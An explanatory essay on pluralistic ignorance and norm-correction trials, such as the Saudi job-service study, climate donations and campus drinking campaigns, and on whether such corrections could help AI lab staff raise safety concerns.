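# Can correcting misperceived norms improve safety culture inside AI labs?

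## How mistaken beliefs about colleagues can keep safety concerns quiet

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view or practice but believe that most of the others accept it. The social psychologist Floyd Allport described the pattern in 1924 and named it in 1931 with his student Daniel Katz, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023). Social scientists have since used the idea to explain student drinking, the survival of racial segregation and the failure of bystanders to act in emergencies. The usual remedy, called norm correction, is to measure what members of the group really think or do and tell them the results. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this inside an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), so whether it would work there is an open question.

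Suppose an engineer at an AI lab is bothered by one of the test results for a model due out on Friday. At the twelve-person release meeting, the lead asks whether anyone has concerns. The engineer sees that the other eleven look calm, assumes they read the same result and found nothing wrong, and decides she has probably misunderstood it. She keeps quiet. Seven of the others have the same doubt and keep quiet for the same reason, partly because she looks calm too.

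That meeting is invented, but something very like it happened in Denver in the mid-1990s. Jennifer Holloway told the story in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A small public health group wanted the city to legalise needle exchange, and the city council refused. One outspoken board member proposed running an exchange anyway, against the law. The vice president, Mary Seawell, disliked the plan, and so did the other seven members of the board. They sat through months of meetings about how to carry it out without objecting. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," Seawell said. When she finally spoke, several others agreed at once. (The quarrel that followed marked the beginning of the end for the group, so speaking up that late had a price.)

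### Why calm faces mislead

The engineer knows her own composure is a front, yet she takes everyone else's at face value. Part of the explanation is the illusion of transparency, which is people's tendency to overestimate how much their feelings show. She thinks her own worry shows, so when her colleagues don't look worried, she infers that they aren't.

The same illusion affects objections that people only hint at. Someone who mildly asks whether everybody is comfortable with the third result may believe she gave a clear warning, when her colleagues heard a routine question. Miller cites research in which managers overestimated how clearly they had delivered negative feedback, but not how clearly they had delivered praise.

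People also think they fear embarrassment more than others do. In an experiment by Miller and Cathy McFarland, published in 1987, some participants were confused by an assignment but too embarrassed to ask the experimenter for help. They assumed that the other participants, who hadn't asked either, weren't confused.

In a large company, most staff never see most of their colleagues, so they judge general opinion from the people they happen to hear, who tend to be the most vocal. At Vassar College in the early 1970s, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, and the researcher who surveyed them attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and faculty. People at an AI lab will underestimate how worried their colleagues are about safety if the most visible staff are the most eager to ship, but they may overestimate it if the most worried staff post the most on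 internal channels.

*The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) simulates the silent meeting. Each person has a private inclination to speak or stay silent, and a visible behaviour. Everyone in a group of $G$ people starts silent. Members then take turns in random order, and each one either shows their true inclination or copies the group. A person who copies will speak with probability $(n/G)^{1-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number who have already spoken and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A higher $\gamma$ gives a few early speakers more influence. A copier always stays silent while $n$ is zero, so the first speaker must be someone showing their true inclination. After one person in a group of 20 has spoken, the next copier speaks with a probability of about 74% if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about 22% if it is 0.5.

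The simulation contains no data from real meetings, so those percentages don't describe any real group of people. It does show how much can depend on the first person to speak. Simulated people who break their silence in one meeting start the next one silent again. Lütz and Wardil assumed this, but it seems a fair description of many workplaces. Where it holds, a single correction might wear off quickly.

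### Beliefs about beliefs, and two kinds of norm

The engineer's idea of what her colleagues think is a second-order belief, which just means a belief about what other people believe. When a group's second-order beliefs are wrong in the same direction, the group has a misperceived norm: a gap between what it does or approves of and what its members think it does or approves of. Pluralistic ignorance is the special case in which a majority takes itself for a minority. (Miller applies the term to any systematic misjudgement of one's peers. The narrower sense is handier for a lab, since a majority that doesn't know it is one has the most to learn from a correction.)

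*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve or disapprove of doing. The engineer may be right about the descriptive norm. If hardly anybody questions a release, a poster saying so would be accurate, but it would only give her more reason to stay quiet. She is more likely to be wrong about what her colleagues privately think of the release, or what they would think of someone who questioned it.

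Questioning it would be an example of what organisational researchers call voice, which means raising a concern, doubt or suggestion with someone inside the organisation who could act on it. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger through a formal channel or to someone outside. Safety culture is broader than both. It covers the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals, such as Friday's release date. It includes voice, but also things like following a tedious security rule when nobody is checking. Correcting mistaken beliefs about colleagues could therefore get more people to speak up without changing much else about the culture.

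### False consensus and real minorities

A well-known finding, which psychologists call false consensus, seems to point the other way. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House demonstrated this in 1977 with 504 Stanford undergraduates, who made a choice or described themselves and then estimated what percentage of their peers would give the same answer. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which recreates classic experiments with AI models as the participants, reports that the students' own answers raised their estimates on several different questions.

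A worried engineer may well lean a little towards assuming that her colleagues are worried too, and still badly underestimate how many are. Suppose a lab has 100 staff, of whom 70 are worried about a release. The worried staff guess, on average, that 40% of the staff are worried, and the others guess 20%. The worried staff give the higher estimate, which is false consensus. But the average guess across all staff is 34%, less than half the true figure, and the worried majority thinks it is a minority, which is pluralistic ignorance. Miller explains that false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others' views, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the average estimate and the truth, so one survey can show both.

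A related problem is that people tend to rate themselves above average on admirable traits. At a company where caution is admired, employees may tick "I care more about safety than most people here" because it flatters them. If everyone ticks it, the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate their colleagues will come partly from inflated self-ratings, and a correction based on those ratings would overstate how concerned people are.

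Or the engineer may be right that few colleagues share the concern. If only two people out of twelve have doubts, there is no misperception to correct, and publishing the figure might permanently silence both of them. Those two might still be right about the model, since the number of people who are worried is weak evidence of whether the worry is justified. That is a strong reason to measure opinion before deciding what to publish.

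### Drinking at Princeton

Many studies have found pluralistic ignorance about alcohol among college students, including a 1993 paper by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. They surveyed Princeton undergraduates in four studies, three of which Liu and colleagues describe. In the first, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. They also marked the range in which they thought half of all students fell. The second study, with 242 students, added a question about friends and varied whether students rated themselves or others first. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, and Schroeder and Prentice add that they also rated themselves as less comfortable than their friends. They also overestimated how similar other students' comfort levels were.

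Another campus survey, by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz in 1986, shows more clearly how large such a gap can be. Almost two thirds of the students chose the moderate view that getting drunk now and then is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements as their own view, but over 60% picked one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

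The study most relevant to speaking up involved 94 students and a campus ban on beer kegs. Prentice and Miller measured how out of step each student felt with the others, how willing they were to act on the issue, and how alienated they felt. The misperception was associated with less willingness to act and more alienation. This is a correlation, though, and students who feel they don't belong might both stay out of campus politics and imagine that everyone disagrees with them.

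The remaining study followed students over time and found that the men's private attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly ascribed to the average student. For a lab, this may be the most uncomfortable of the four results, because doubts that people never voice may fade. If worried staff gradually adopt the view they wrongly ascribe to their colleagues, their belief about their colleagues will become true, and a survey a year later will find no gap.

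It is unclear how much of this carries over to engineers. The students risked some awkwardness at parties, but not their salaries. A deeper difference is that comfort with drinking is a matter of taste, whereas a model's safety is partly a matter of fact, and the apparent calm of eleven competent colleagues is some evidence about the facts. The engineer is reasonable to take that calm into account, but she can't tell that it is mostly an act.

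Corporate boards offer a closer comparison. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argue that when a company does badly, its outside directors tend to underestimate how much their fellow directors share their concerns about strategy, which makes them less likely to speak up. They surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public corporations. According to Holloway, directors were likely to keep their doubts to themselves when nobody else on the board expressed any, and the problem was most likely on boards whose members had few friendships and came from different backgrounds. A fast-growing lab that mixes researchers, engineers and lawyers could easily meet both conditions. Still, directors, unlike most employees, have a formal duty to question strategy.

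### What has to go right

For a norm correction to make a lab safer, five things have to hold:

1. There is a gap between what staff think and what they believe their colleagues think.
2. Staff believe the correction when they see it.
3. The mistaken belief was what held them back.
4. Once it is gone, they act: they raise the concern, or follow the security practice.
5. The organisation responds.

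If any one of these links breaks, the effect stops, so each needs its own evidence. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time.

AI lab staff may already judge their colleagues' views accurately. Miller points out that people are generally very good at estimating how common opinions and habits are around them, and that striking errors are exceptions. Only measurement can show whether lab staff are one of those exceptions. People may also doubt a correction, because it asks them to overrule what they have seen for themselves. Even when they do change their estimates, they rarely move all the way to the published figure. Explaining how they came to be misled helps.

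The link between the mistaken belief and the silence is harder to judge. Katz and Richard Schanck wrote in 1938 that American Prohibition collapsed once an objective check revealed what the public thought of it. Miller thinks a correction works well on people who hold back out of respect for what they think the majority wants. It does less for someone afraid of a rebuke. Learning that most colleagues would approve lowers her estimate of how many might object, but a single objector is enough to rebuke her, and in a company that person may write her performance review. That fear could persist whatever a survey showed, as could a firm belief that speaking up is pointless.

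Correcting mistaken beliefs about peers also changes some behaviours more easily than others. In 2005 Chernoff and Davison corrected college students' beliefs about how much sexual risk their peers took. Over the next six months the women reported fewer partners and the men reported using condoms more, but neither group reported talking more with partners about safe sex, although participants had set themselves that goal. Telling a release lead that the model isn't ready looks a lot like having that awkward conversation. Following a security rule looks more like the behaviours that changed, so a correction might improve security practice more than it encourages people to raise concerns.

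Messages to staff cannot change how the organisation responds to their concerns. *Social Norms Approach*, a statement of the method's principles by its own advocates, warns that an environment favouring the unhealthy choice can undermine a campaign, and that real change in behaviour takes more than a year. In a lab, an example of such an environment might be a release date that never moves, whatever concerns staff raise.

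## Trials in which correcting a norm changed behaviour

In three well-known trials, people changed their behaviour after learning what their peers actually thought. The trials dealt with women's jobs in Saudi Arabia, climate donations in the United States and drinking among American students. None of them required anyone to tell a manager that a product was unsafe, so how useful they are to an AI lab depends on why the corrections worked and whether the same conditions hold there.

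### Saudi husbands and their wives' jobs

Few married women in Saudi Arabia worked outside the home in 2017, and husbands usually had the final say. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether husbands were reluctant to let their wives work because they misjudged what other men thought about it. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and brought them to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same part of the city, and on average, each man knew about half of the others.

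The men filled in an anonymous survey on their phones. Of the 500, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess earned a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

Half of the men, picked at random, then saw charts of how the men in the room had answered that question and a similar one about partly segregated workplaces. The other half saw no charts. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that emails women links to openings for jobs outside the home.

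The table gives the results, along with those from a phone follow-up three to five months later and a separate experiment with women looking for work. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have shifted each estimate.

| Outcome | No correction | Correction | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% | 9 (1 to 16) |
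| Months later: wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% | 10 (4 to 17) |
| Months later: wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% | 5 (1 to 8) |
| Months later: wife had one | 7.4% | 9.4% | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Woman chose a one-day job outside the home | 18.1% | 33.3% | 15 (5 to 25) |
| Woman turned up for it | 15.3% | 26.5% | 11 (2 to 21) |

The sign-up result is a bit shaky on its own, since its interval nearly reaches zero. It does have the right shape. Among men who hadn't overestimated support, the charts raised sign-ups from 21% to 34%. Among men who had guessed too high, sign-ups went from 31% to 28%, a change that could easily be chance. (So could the difference between those two groups of men, with a p-value of about 0.12.)

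The follow-up is more persuasive, though its numbers are small. The researchers reached 381 of the men by phone and matched them to their earlier answers. Of the 191 who had seen the charts, 31 said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 11 of the 190 who hadn't. Eleven men who had seen the charts said their wives had interviewed for such a job, compared with 2 who hadn't. The numbers who said their wives had such a job, 18 and 14, were too close to show a difference. All of these figures rely on the husbands' own reports.

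Part of the rise in applications may come from the job service itself, because a woman who gets job adverts every week is more likely to apply for something. Bursztyn and colleagues can't fully separate this effect from that of the change in beliefs. But the change in beliefs did last. Men who had seen the charts estimated on average that 57% of people in their neighbourhood would agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home, while the other men estimated 44%. If the neighbours were as supportive as the men in the hotel, seeing a chart once had closed less than a third of the gap between estimated and actual support. If a lab publishes a survey result once, staff will probably adjust their beliefs towards it but not remember the figure itself.

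The second experiment is closer to a workplace. In early 2020 a Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day of work as interviewers. They could work by phone from home for 200 riyals, or face to face in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus transport. Every woman heard that the company supported women joining the labour force. Half also heard, in a sentence or two, that 82% of about 1,500 young married Saudi men had said women should be allowed to work outside the home. The women who heard this were nearly twice as likely to choose the malls.

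Interviewing strangers in a mall is very public work, so corrections can clearly affect visible acts. The company told the women what young married men thought, rather than what other women thought. This matters because men were the people whose disapproval might have worried them. The equivalent in a lab would be to tell engineers what managers think of people who question a release, rather than that other engineers are worried too.

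Still, the company wanted the women to say yes and paid them 20% more for it. An engineer who tries to delay a launch can't normally count on the company wanting the delay or paying extra for it.

### American donors

Andre, Boneva and colleagues ran a much larger trial and found a much smaller effect (*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, 2024). Of the 2,000 American adults they surveyed in March 2021, 62% said they tried to fight global warming and 79% said that people in the US should try. On average, respondents guessed that these shares were 51% and 61%, so they underestimated how many Americans try and, by a wider margin, how many think people should.

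Some of that gap might have come from people exaggerating their own virtue. To check, the researchers later asked a new sample to guess how much the first group had donated to a climate charity when real money was at stake. The average guess was $128 and the true average was $225.

In April 2021 another 6,000 people took the survey, in three random groups of about 2,000. One group learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, another learned that 79% think people should, and the third saw neither figure. Each message said its figure came from a recent survey of 2,000 people from all parts of the population, and ended with a graph that stayed on screen for at least five seconds. Everyone then divided $450 between themselves and the charity, which offsets carbon emissions. The researchers carried out the choices of only 25 participants, drawn at random, so a generous answer had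 well under a 1% chance of costing the participant any money.

People who saw no figure gave $249 on average. Seeing the 79% figure raised donations by $16, or 6.3% (95% confidence interval about $6 to $25), and seeing the 62% figure raised them by $12, or 4.7% (about $3 to $21). As in Riyadh, most of the effect seemed to come from people who had started out too pessimistic, though the difference between them and the rest could again be chance.

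Support for climate policies such as a carbon tax also rose, by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, so this is a small shift.) The trial found no clear effect on political activism, which the survey measured by asking whether people were willing to volunteer, attend a protest or contact a government official. The estimated effects were 0.01 and 0.04 standard deviations, neither distinguishable from zero, though the trial can't rule out an effect as large as the one on policy support. Activism is the outcome most like voicing a concern, and the estimates were small even though people only had to say they were willing to act.

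Andre and colleagues suggest that activism is harder to shift because it is more demanding. They also suggest that if you learn that lots of people are on your side, you may decide they can manage the protest without you.

Sceptics responded most. The 62% figure raised donations by $39 among people who didn't believe that humans cause climate change, and by $24 among those who weren't worried about global warming. It had no clear effect on people who did believe or did worry. The pattern was weaker for the 79% figure, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. Still, the finding doesn't fit well with the usual account of pluralistic ignorance, in which a correction frees people to act on a view they already hold. The sceptics didn't hold the majority view, and they seem to have moved towards it because most people held it.

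The usual explanation fits the Riyadh trial better, because most of the men already approved of women working outside the home, and the estimated effect of the charts stayed the same when Bursztyn and colleagues analysed only those men.

It matters which of the two happens in a lab. Getting the unconvinced to go along is fine if the goal is for everyone to follow a security rule, since the rule works whether or not they believe in it. It is much less useful when the lab needs information from people, such as an engineer who has seen a bad test result. A correction that mainly moves colleagues who have no such result will increase agreement that safety matters without getting the result reported.

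The donors decided within minutes of reading the message. Andre and colleagues accept that the effect of a single message may fade, and that explaining the charity's work may have helped.

### Students who discussed the misperception itself

In a study by Schroeder and Prentice, some first-year students discussed pluralistic ignorance, in this case students' mistaken beliefs about drinking norms. Others discussed how an individual makes decisions in a drinking situation. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second.

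The students in the earlier Princeton surveys had overestimated both how comfortable their peers were with drinking and how similar their peers' views on it were. The second mistake may matter more than it seems to, because a student who thinks everybody is relaxed about heavy drinking expects to be the odd one out if she stops after one beer. She could expect some company if she thought that the average classmate was fairly relaxed about it but that opinions varied.

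The discussion could have reduced drinking in two ways. It could have lowered students' estimates of how comfortable their classmates were with drinking, so that a student who used to rate the average classmate's comfort at 8 out of 11 now rated it at 6 and drank less. Or it could have left her estimate at 8 but reduced the pressure she felt to conform, because once she knew that many people were only pretending to be comfortable, she worried less about what they would think if she didn't join in.

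Schroeder and Prentice's other results suggested the second explanation, that the discussion had weakened the norm's prescriptive strength, meaning how strongly students felt they ought to live up to it. The evidence is indirect, but if this explanation is right, a researcher who only asked students to estimate their classmates' views before and after could have concluded that the discussion had failed.

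It would also mean that posters and conversations work differently. A poster shows people a number, while in a conversation they can hear classmates admit that they had been pretending, and everyone present knows that everyone else heard it too. For the engineer in the release meeting, that shared knowledge may matter more than the number, because it changes what the other eleven people would think of her if she spoke.

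The trial has clear weaknesses. Students reported their own drinking, and those who had discussed their peers' private discomfort with drinking may have felt less inclined to boast about it. The trial also compared only two kinds of discussion. It shows that talking about peers led to less reported drinking than talking about individual decisions, but not how either would compare with no discussion.

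### How typical these results are

Gaps of this kind are common. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers from the previous two decades, mostly in economics, which between them measured 434 beliefs about other people. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even with that allowance, a majority of respondents guessed correctly for only about a fifth of the beliefs they analysed. The errors also tended to go the same way. In almost half of the cases, people on one side of the truth outnumbered those on the other by more than 2.5 to 1. (Published papers probably overstate all this, since a study that finds no misperception makes for a dull paper.)

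One finding that should lower expectations for a lab is that people judged members of their own group more accurately than members of other groups. Most of that evidence comes from American Democrats and Republicans guessing each other's opinions, so it may not apply to labs. If it does, safety researchers and product staff would each have a fairly good idea of what their own teammates think and a poor idea of what the other team thinks. The misperceptions worth correcting might then be the ones teams have about each other.

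Telling people the truth usually changes their beliefs. It moved them in the intended direction in every paper but one, and in about 40% of the studies it moved them at least halfway to the truth. The six studies that used stories, training or direct experience instead of statistics produced three of the five largest shifts. The sample is small, and those studies differed from the others in many ways, but the result is consistent with the effect of the students' discussion.

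Behaviour is harder to change. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang use a measure called the persuasion rate. When everyone in the treated group gets the message and nobody in the control group does, it is

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{1 - y_C}$$

where $y_T$ is the share of the treated group who act and $y_C$ is the share of the control group who act. The denominator is there because a message can't convert somebody who would have acted anyway. For the Saudi sign-ups, the rate is (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11%. In other words, roughly one in nine of the men who would otherwise have taken the gift card chose the job service.

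That is a good result for this field. Only about a third of the studies had a rate above 10%, and the vast majority of those measured behaviour immediately after the message. Many of the studies that measured it later found modest effects or almost none. The Saudi trial is unusual because the same formula gives a rate of about 11% for the wives' job applications months later. A lab that planned around the Saudi result would be assuming one of the better outcomes on record.

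Bursztyn and Yang show that large changes in belief are often followed by only small changes in behaviour. They offer two main explanations. The new belief may wear off before people have a chance to act on it, or the old belief may never have been the real reason for the behaviour. For example, someone who dislikes immigrants and learns that they commit less crime than he thought may switch to believing that they take people's jobs. Bursztyn and Yang don't count how many corrections changed beliefs but not behaviour.

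Similarly, an engineer could learn that most of her colleagues share her doubts about a release, and then assume that management has already decided.

Early and late results are hard to compare because very few of the studies measured the same behaviour at both times. The studies that measured behaviour later were also more often about politics, where behaviour may be harder to change for reasons unrelated to the delay. The review covers few workplace studies. In one, employees of a Southeast Asian corporation guessed what their peers and managers earned, but none of the 53 papers in the main analysis was about speaking up to an employer.

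### From signing up to speaking up

In the successful trials, there was a large gap between what people thought and what others believed they thought. Participants learned about the views of people whose opinions mattered to them, and the act that followed was usually easy or private, and often both. The Institute for Gender and the Economy suggests that organisations could experiment with how they report the results of workplace climate surveys, but warns that more research is needed on whether this would change behaviour as correcting a misperceived norm did in Saudi Arabia. There are reasons to doubt that it would work as well for safety concerns.

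How far staff at AI labs misjudge their colleagues' views is unknown, and it may depend on how much they already talk. In a 2020 survey of 703 married Saudi men, Bursztyn and colleagues asked how often the subject of women working came up among male friends and relatives. Men who said "very rarely" underestimated support for women working by about 40 percentage points, while those who said "very often" were off by about 4. This is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, with men avoiding the subject because they expect disapproval. Staff at some AI labs argue constantly about the dangers of AI, so they may know each other's general opinions rather well but still have little idea what their colleagues think of a particular release.

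A survey can also show a large gap on one question and a quite different pattern on a related one. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate of support for women's employment, but the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how women's work affects the family. In a lab, nearly everyone might agree that staff should be free to raise safety concerns but underestimate how many others agree. That finding would be accurate and pleasant to publish, but it wouldn't show how many people would back a colleague who asked for a two-week delay.

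The Saudi husbands had little reason to doubt that the figures applied to them, because the figures described men from the same area who were sitting in the same room. A company-wide percentage is easier to dismiss, because an engineer can believe that 80% of the company would welcome her question and still think her own team is in the other 20%. A figure for her team would be more convincing, but in a team of twelve it might reveal who said what.

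The most serious difference between these trials and an AI lab is probably the act required. A husband in Riyadh tapped a button on his phone, at a cost of $5, and a donor moved a slider anonymously. Drinking less at a party is visible, but nobody has to announce it. An engineer at a lab has to speak up in front of her colleagues, under her own name, and can't take it back.

The women who took jobs in the malls show that visibility alone doesn't stop a correction from working. The way disapproval harms people may matter more. In the Saudi case, the more neighbours who disapproved of a wife working, the more her family's standing suffered. When a husband learns that 13% of them disapprove, not 37%, the harm he expects falls by about two thirds.

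A release meeting can work very differently. Suppose the engineer believes that each of her eleven colleagues has a 60% chance of resenting her for holding things up, and a survey convinces her that the true figure is 20%. If one resentful colleague is enough to make her life difficult, what she cares about is the chance that there is at least one. Treating the colleagues as independent, that chance was $1 - 0.4^{11}$, which is over 99.9%. It is now $1 - 0.8^{11}$, or about 91%. She has completely accepted a large correction and has almost as much reason to keep quiet as before. If the only person she fears is her manager, and she thinks of the manager as a typical colleague, her risk drops from 60% to 20%, and the correction has done her some good. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any group where one opponent can do most of the harm.)

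An employee with a safety concern may also decide that somebody else will raise it. A Saudi husband gains nothing by waiting for other men's wives to apply for jobs, because their applications don't get his own wife a job. But a safety concern only needs to reach the right person once. If 70 of 100 staff share the concern, each can reasonably hope that one of the other 69 will mention it, and learning this figure from a survey could strengthen that hope. Andre and colleagues raised the same problem about protests. It would matter less for an engineer who knows she is the only person to have seen a particular test result.

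A lab could fairly easily copy one feature of the Saudi trial. A few minutes after the men saw the charts, they received an offer on the same phone that took almost no effort to accept. A lab could publish its survey result on a page that also has a short form for raising a concern, with the option to remain anonymous. Raising a concern would then be more like the acts that corrections have been shown to change, although a release lead could ignore an anonymous note more easily than a colleague who objects in person.

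## Trials that failed and what the pooled evidence shows

Successful trials are easier to publish and remember than failures, so three good results are a poor guide to how well corrections usually work. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials, is a better guide. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised studies of health messages about what other people do or approve of. The studies had 85,759 participants and covered diet, health screening, vaccination, doctors' prescribing and several other behaviours. On average the messages had a small effect, which almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for publication bias.

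### The size of the average effect

To compare such different behaviours, Papakonstantinou and colleagues converted every result to Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_T$ is the average among people who got the message, $\bar{x}_C$ is the average among those who didn't, and $s$ is the standard deviation. The pooled $d$ was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.19. (The abstract rounds the estimate to 0.1, so it seems to sit at the very bottom of its own interval.)

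Suppose 50 people at a lab each know of a different serious problem, and 10 would report theirs. If willingness to report follows a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.14 would raise that number to about 12. Converted the same way, the extra sign-ups among the Saudi husbands correspond to a $d$ of about 0.25.

Even 0.14 is probably too high. Small studies have noisy results, so they need a large effect to look convincing. If researchers and journals publish only the convincing ones, the published small studies will show bigger effects than the large studies, inflating the average. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found too many small studies with large positive effects, which is what publication bias would produce.

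The adjustment, called robust Bayesian meta-analysis, fits many statistical models to the same 89 results. The models differ in whether they assume the messages have an effect and in how they treat publication bias. Some assume that every study gets published, while others estimate how much less likely a weak result is to appear in print, or how far effects shrink as studies become more precise. The final estimate averages all the models, with more weight on those that fit the data better. It was 0.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.00 to 0.09. The data were about 260 times as likely under the models with publication bias as under the models without it.

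A small benefit is still possible, since at the top of that interval the 10 reports would become 11. The strength of the evidence for no effect is also unclear. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call it strong in one place and moderate in another, and the Bayes factor they print for it, 0.11, would favour an effect if their notation were consistent. They probably printed the reciprocal of the number they meant, because the adjusted estimate fits their description better than it fits 0.11.

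When the researchers kept only the studies with a low risk of bias, the unadjusted effect rose to 0.19, which fits poorly with the adjustment. Small studies can also legitimately show larger effects if researchers with few participants take more care with each one.

The 89 individual results ranged from −0.43 to 1.19, and 18 were below zero. One of the largest, 0.99, came from Perkins's evaluation of a 15-month statewide media campaign about drinking. Many of the other studies used a single message or letter. Papakonstantinou and colleagues had planned to find out which messages work best, but after adjustment, none of the factors they examined (message type, delivery method, behaviour and audience) made a clear difference.

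For anyone interested in misperceived norms, the review's most important finding may be that only 10 of the 89 studies asked participants beforehand what they thought the norm was. Only 17 checked whether participants had noticed or understood the message. In most of the studies, then, nobody knows whether participants misperceived the norm to begin with, or whether the message changed their minds.

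Some of the messages didn't really correct a misperception. One invited shoppers to swap to a product that customers with similar groceries had chosen, which might work as a recommendation. Of the 89 studies, 79 told people only about descriptive norms, four only about injunctive norms, and six about both. The engineer in the release meeting mainly needs to know what her colleagues would think of her for objecting, and very few of the studies tested a message of that kind.

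### The dispute over campus drinking

Papakonstantinou and colleagues left out trials on student drinking because there are so many that they would have dominated the result. Campaigners have used norm corrections on campuses since the 1990s, mostly through posters with slogans like "Most students have five or fewer drinks when they party". Researchers have argued about the results for nearly as long.

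*Perception and Reality* (Wechsler, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) compared 37 colleges that ran social norms campaigns with 61 that didn't, using student surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001. At the colleges with campaigns, drinking didn't fall on any of seven measures and rose on two. But the colleges weren't randomly assigned. Those with campaigns tended to be larger and to have more drinking, as you would expect if colleges start campaigns in response to heavy drinking.

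Perkins, who had helped to develop the method, replied in a statement from Hobart and William Smith Colleges (2003), where he taught. Some colleges in the study had contributed as few as 50 or 60 students. Worse, the researchers had asked one administrator at each college whether it had run a social norms campaign, without defining the term. Almost 40% said yes, which would imply about 1,500 campaigns nationwide in the 1990s, but Perkins thought it would have been hard to find more than a hundred colleges really using the method then. A college could count as having a campaign even if it had publicised its rate of binge drinking, which is the opposite of what the method recommends. Michael Haines, who ran a national centre promoting the campaigns, said that "schools that do lousy social norms don't get good results."

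These criticisms were fair, and a randomised trial soon seemed to support them. In *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 18 colleges either to run a campaign based on their own students' data or to run none. They surveyed about 2,800 students at the start and about 2,900 three years later. Students at the campaign colleges gave lower estimates of their peers' drinking than students at the other colleges, and reported drinking less themselves on all five measures. Adjusting for perceptions reduced the estimated effect on drinking by between 16% and 40%, so the change in perceptions explained part of the effect but probably not most of it.

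The same team then repeated the trial at 14 colleges, where three years of campaigning had no significant effect on what students believed about their peers or on how much they drank (DeJong, Schneider and colleagues, 2009, same title, subtitled *A Replication Failure*). Because students' beliefs didn't change, the trial couldn't show how changing them would affect drinking, but it did show that a college can advertise an accurate figure for three years without getting students to believe it.

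Defenders of the campaigns have three main explanations for failures like this.

Some trials may have failed because students didn't see enough of the campaign or didn't believe it. In the successful trial, colleges with more intense campaigns saw larger effects. However, random assignment decided only which colleges ran a campaign, not how intense it was, and colleges with more intense campaigns may also have done other things about drinking. In *An exploratory cluster randomised trial* (Moore, Williams and colleagues, 2013), which covered 50 Welsh halls of residence, 80% of students in halls with the campaign saw the posters, but so did 43% of those in the other halls. Only slightly more than half of the students found the messages credible.

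In Antwerp, the university and the city ran a social media campaign to correct students' misperceptions about drinking. *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* reports that these misperceptions fell in comparison with those of students in Ghent, especially among students who had seen the campaign, but that drinking didn't change significantly. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the campaign appears to have reached students and corrected their beliefs without changing their drinking, a result that poor exposure can't explain.

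Perkins argued that colleges often undercut their own campaigns by publicising how dangerous and widespread heavy drinking is. *Misperceiving the college drinking norm and related problems* (Perkins, Haines and Rice, 2005) analysed surveys of 76,145 students at 130 colleges. At some colleges, students who had received information about alcohol estimated their peers' drinking more accurately than students who had not. At others, their estimates were no more accurate, or were less accurate. This is consistent with Perkins's argument, but the evidence is correlational, and colleges with mixed messages may differ in other ways.

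**Local alcohol supply.** DeJong and colleagues pooled both trials in *Alcohol prevention on college campuses* (2011), with 19,838 students at 32 colleges, to test whether the replication had failed because its colleges had many bars nearby. The campaigns reduced drinking on three of four measures where there were fewer bars and restaurants selling alcohol, and had no detectable effect where there were more. However, the difference between the two settings was statistically significant for only one measure, and the researchers tested the idea on the same trials that had suggested it. To be convincing, the idea would need to predict the result of a new trial.

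All three explanations are plausible, but each one we accept makes the method look more fragile. If it works only when the campaign is intense, nothing contradicts it and there is little temptation, many organisations shouldn't expect it to work. A lab could expose its staff to the campaign fairly easily, since it can email everyone. It would have more trouble with competing messages, such as praise at an all-hands meeting for a team that shipped a month early.

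The campaigns also appealed to people for reasons unrelated to reducing drinking. Wechsler told the *Lawrence Journal-World* in 2003 that they look great and cost little, and called the approach "a feel good program." The newspaper reported that alcohol manufacturers had helped pay for them. Managers at a lab might like the method for similar reasons. A poster stating that 85% of staff care deeply about safety costs less than delaying a release and makes the company look good.

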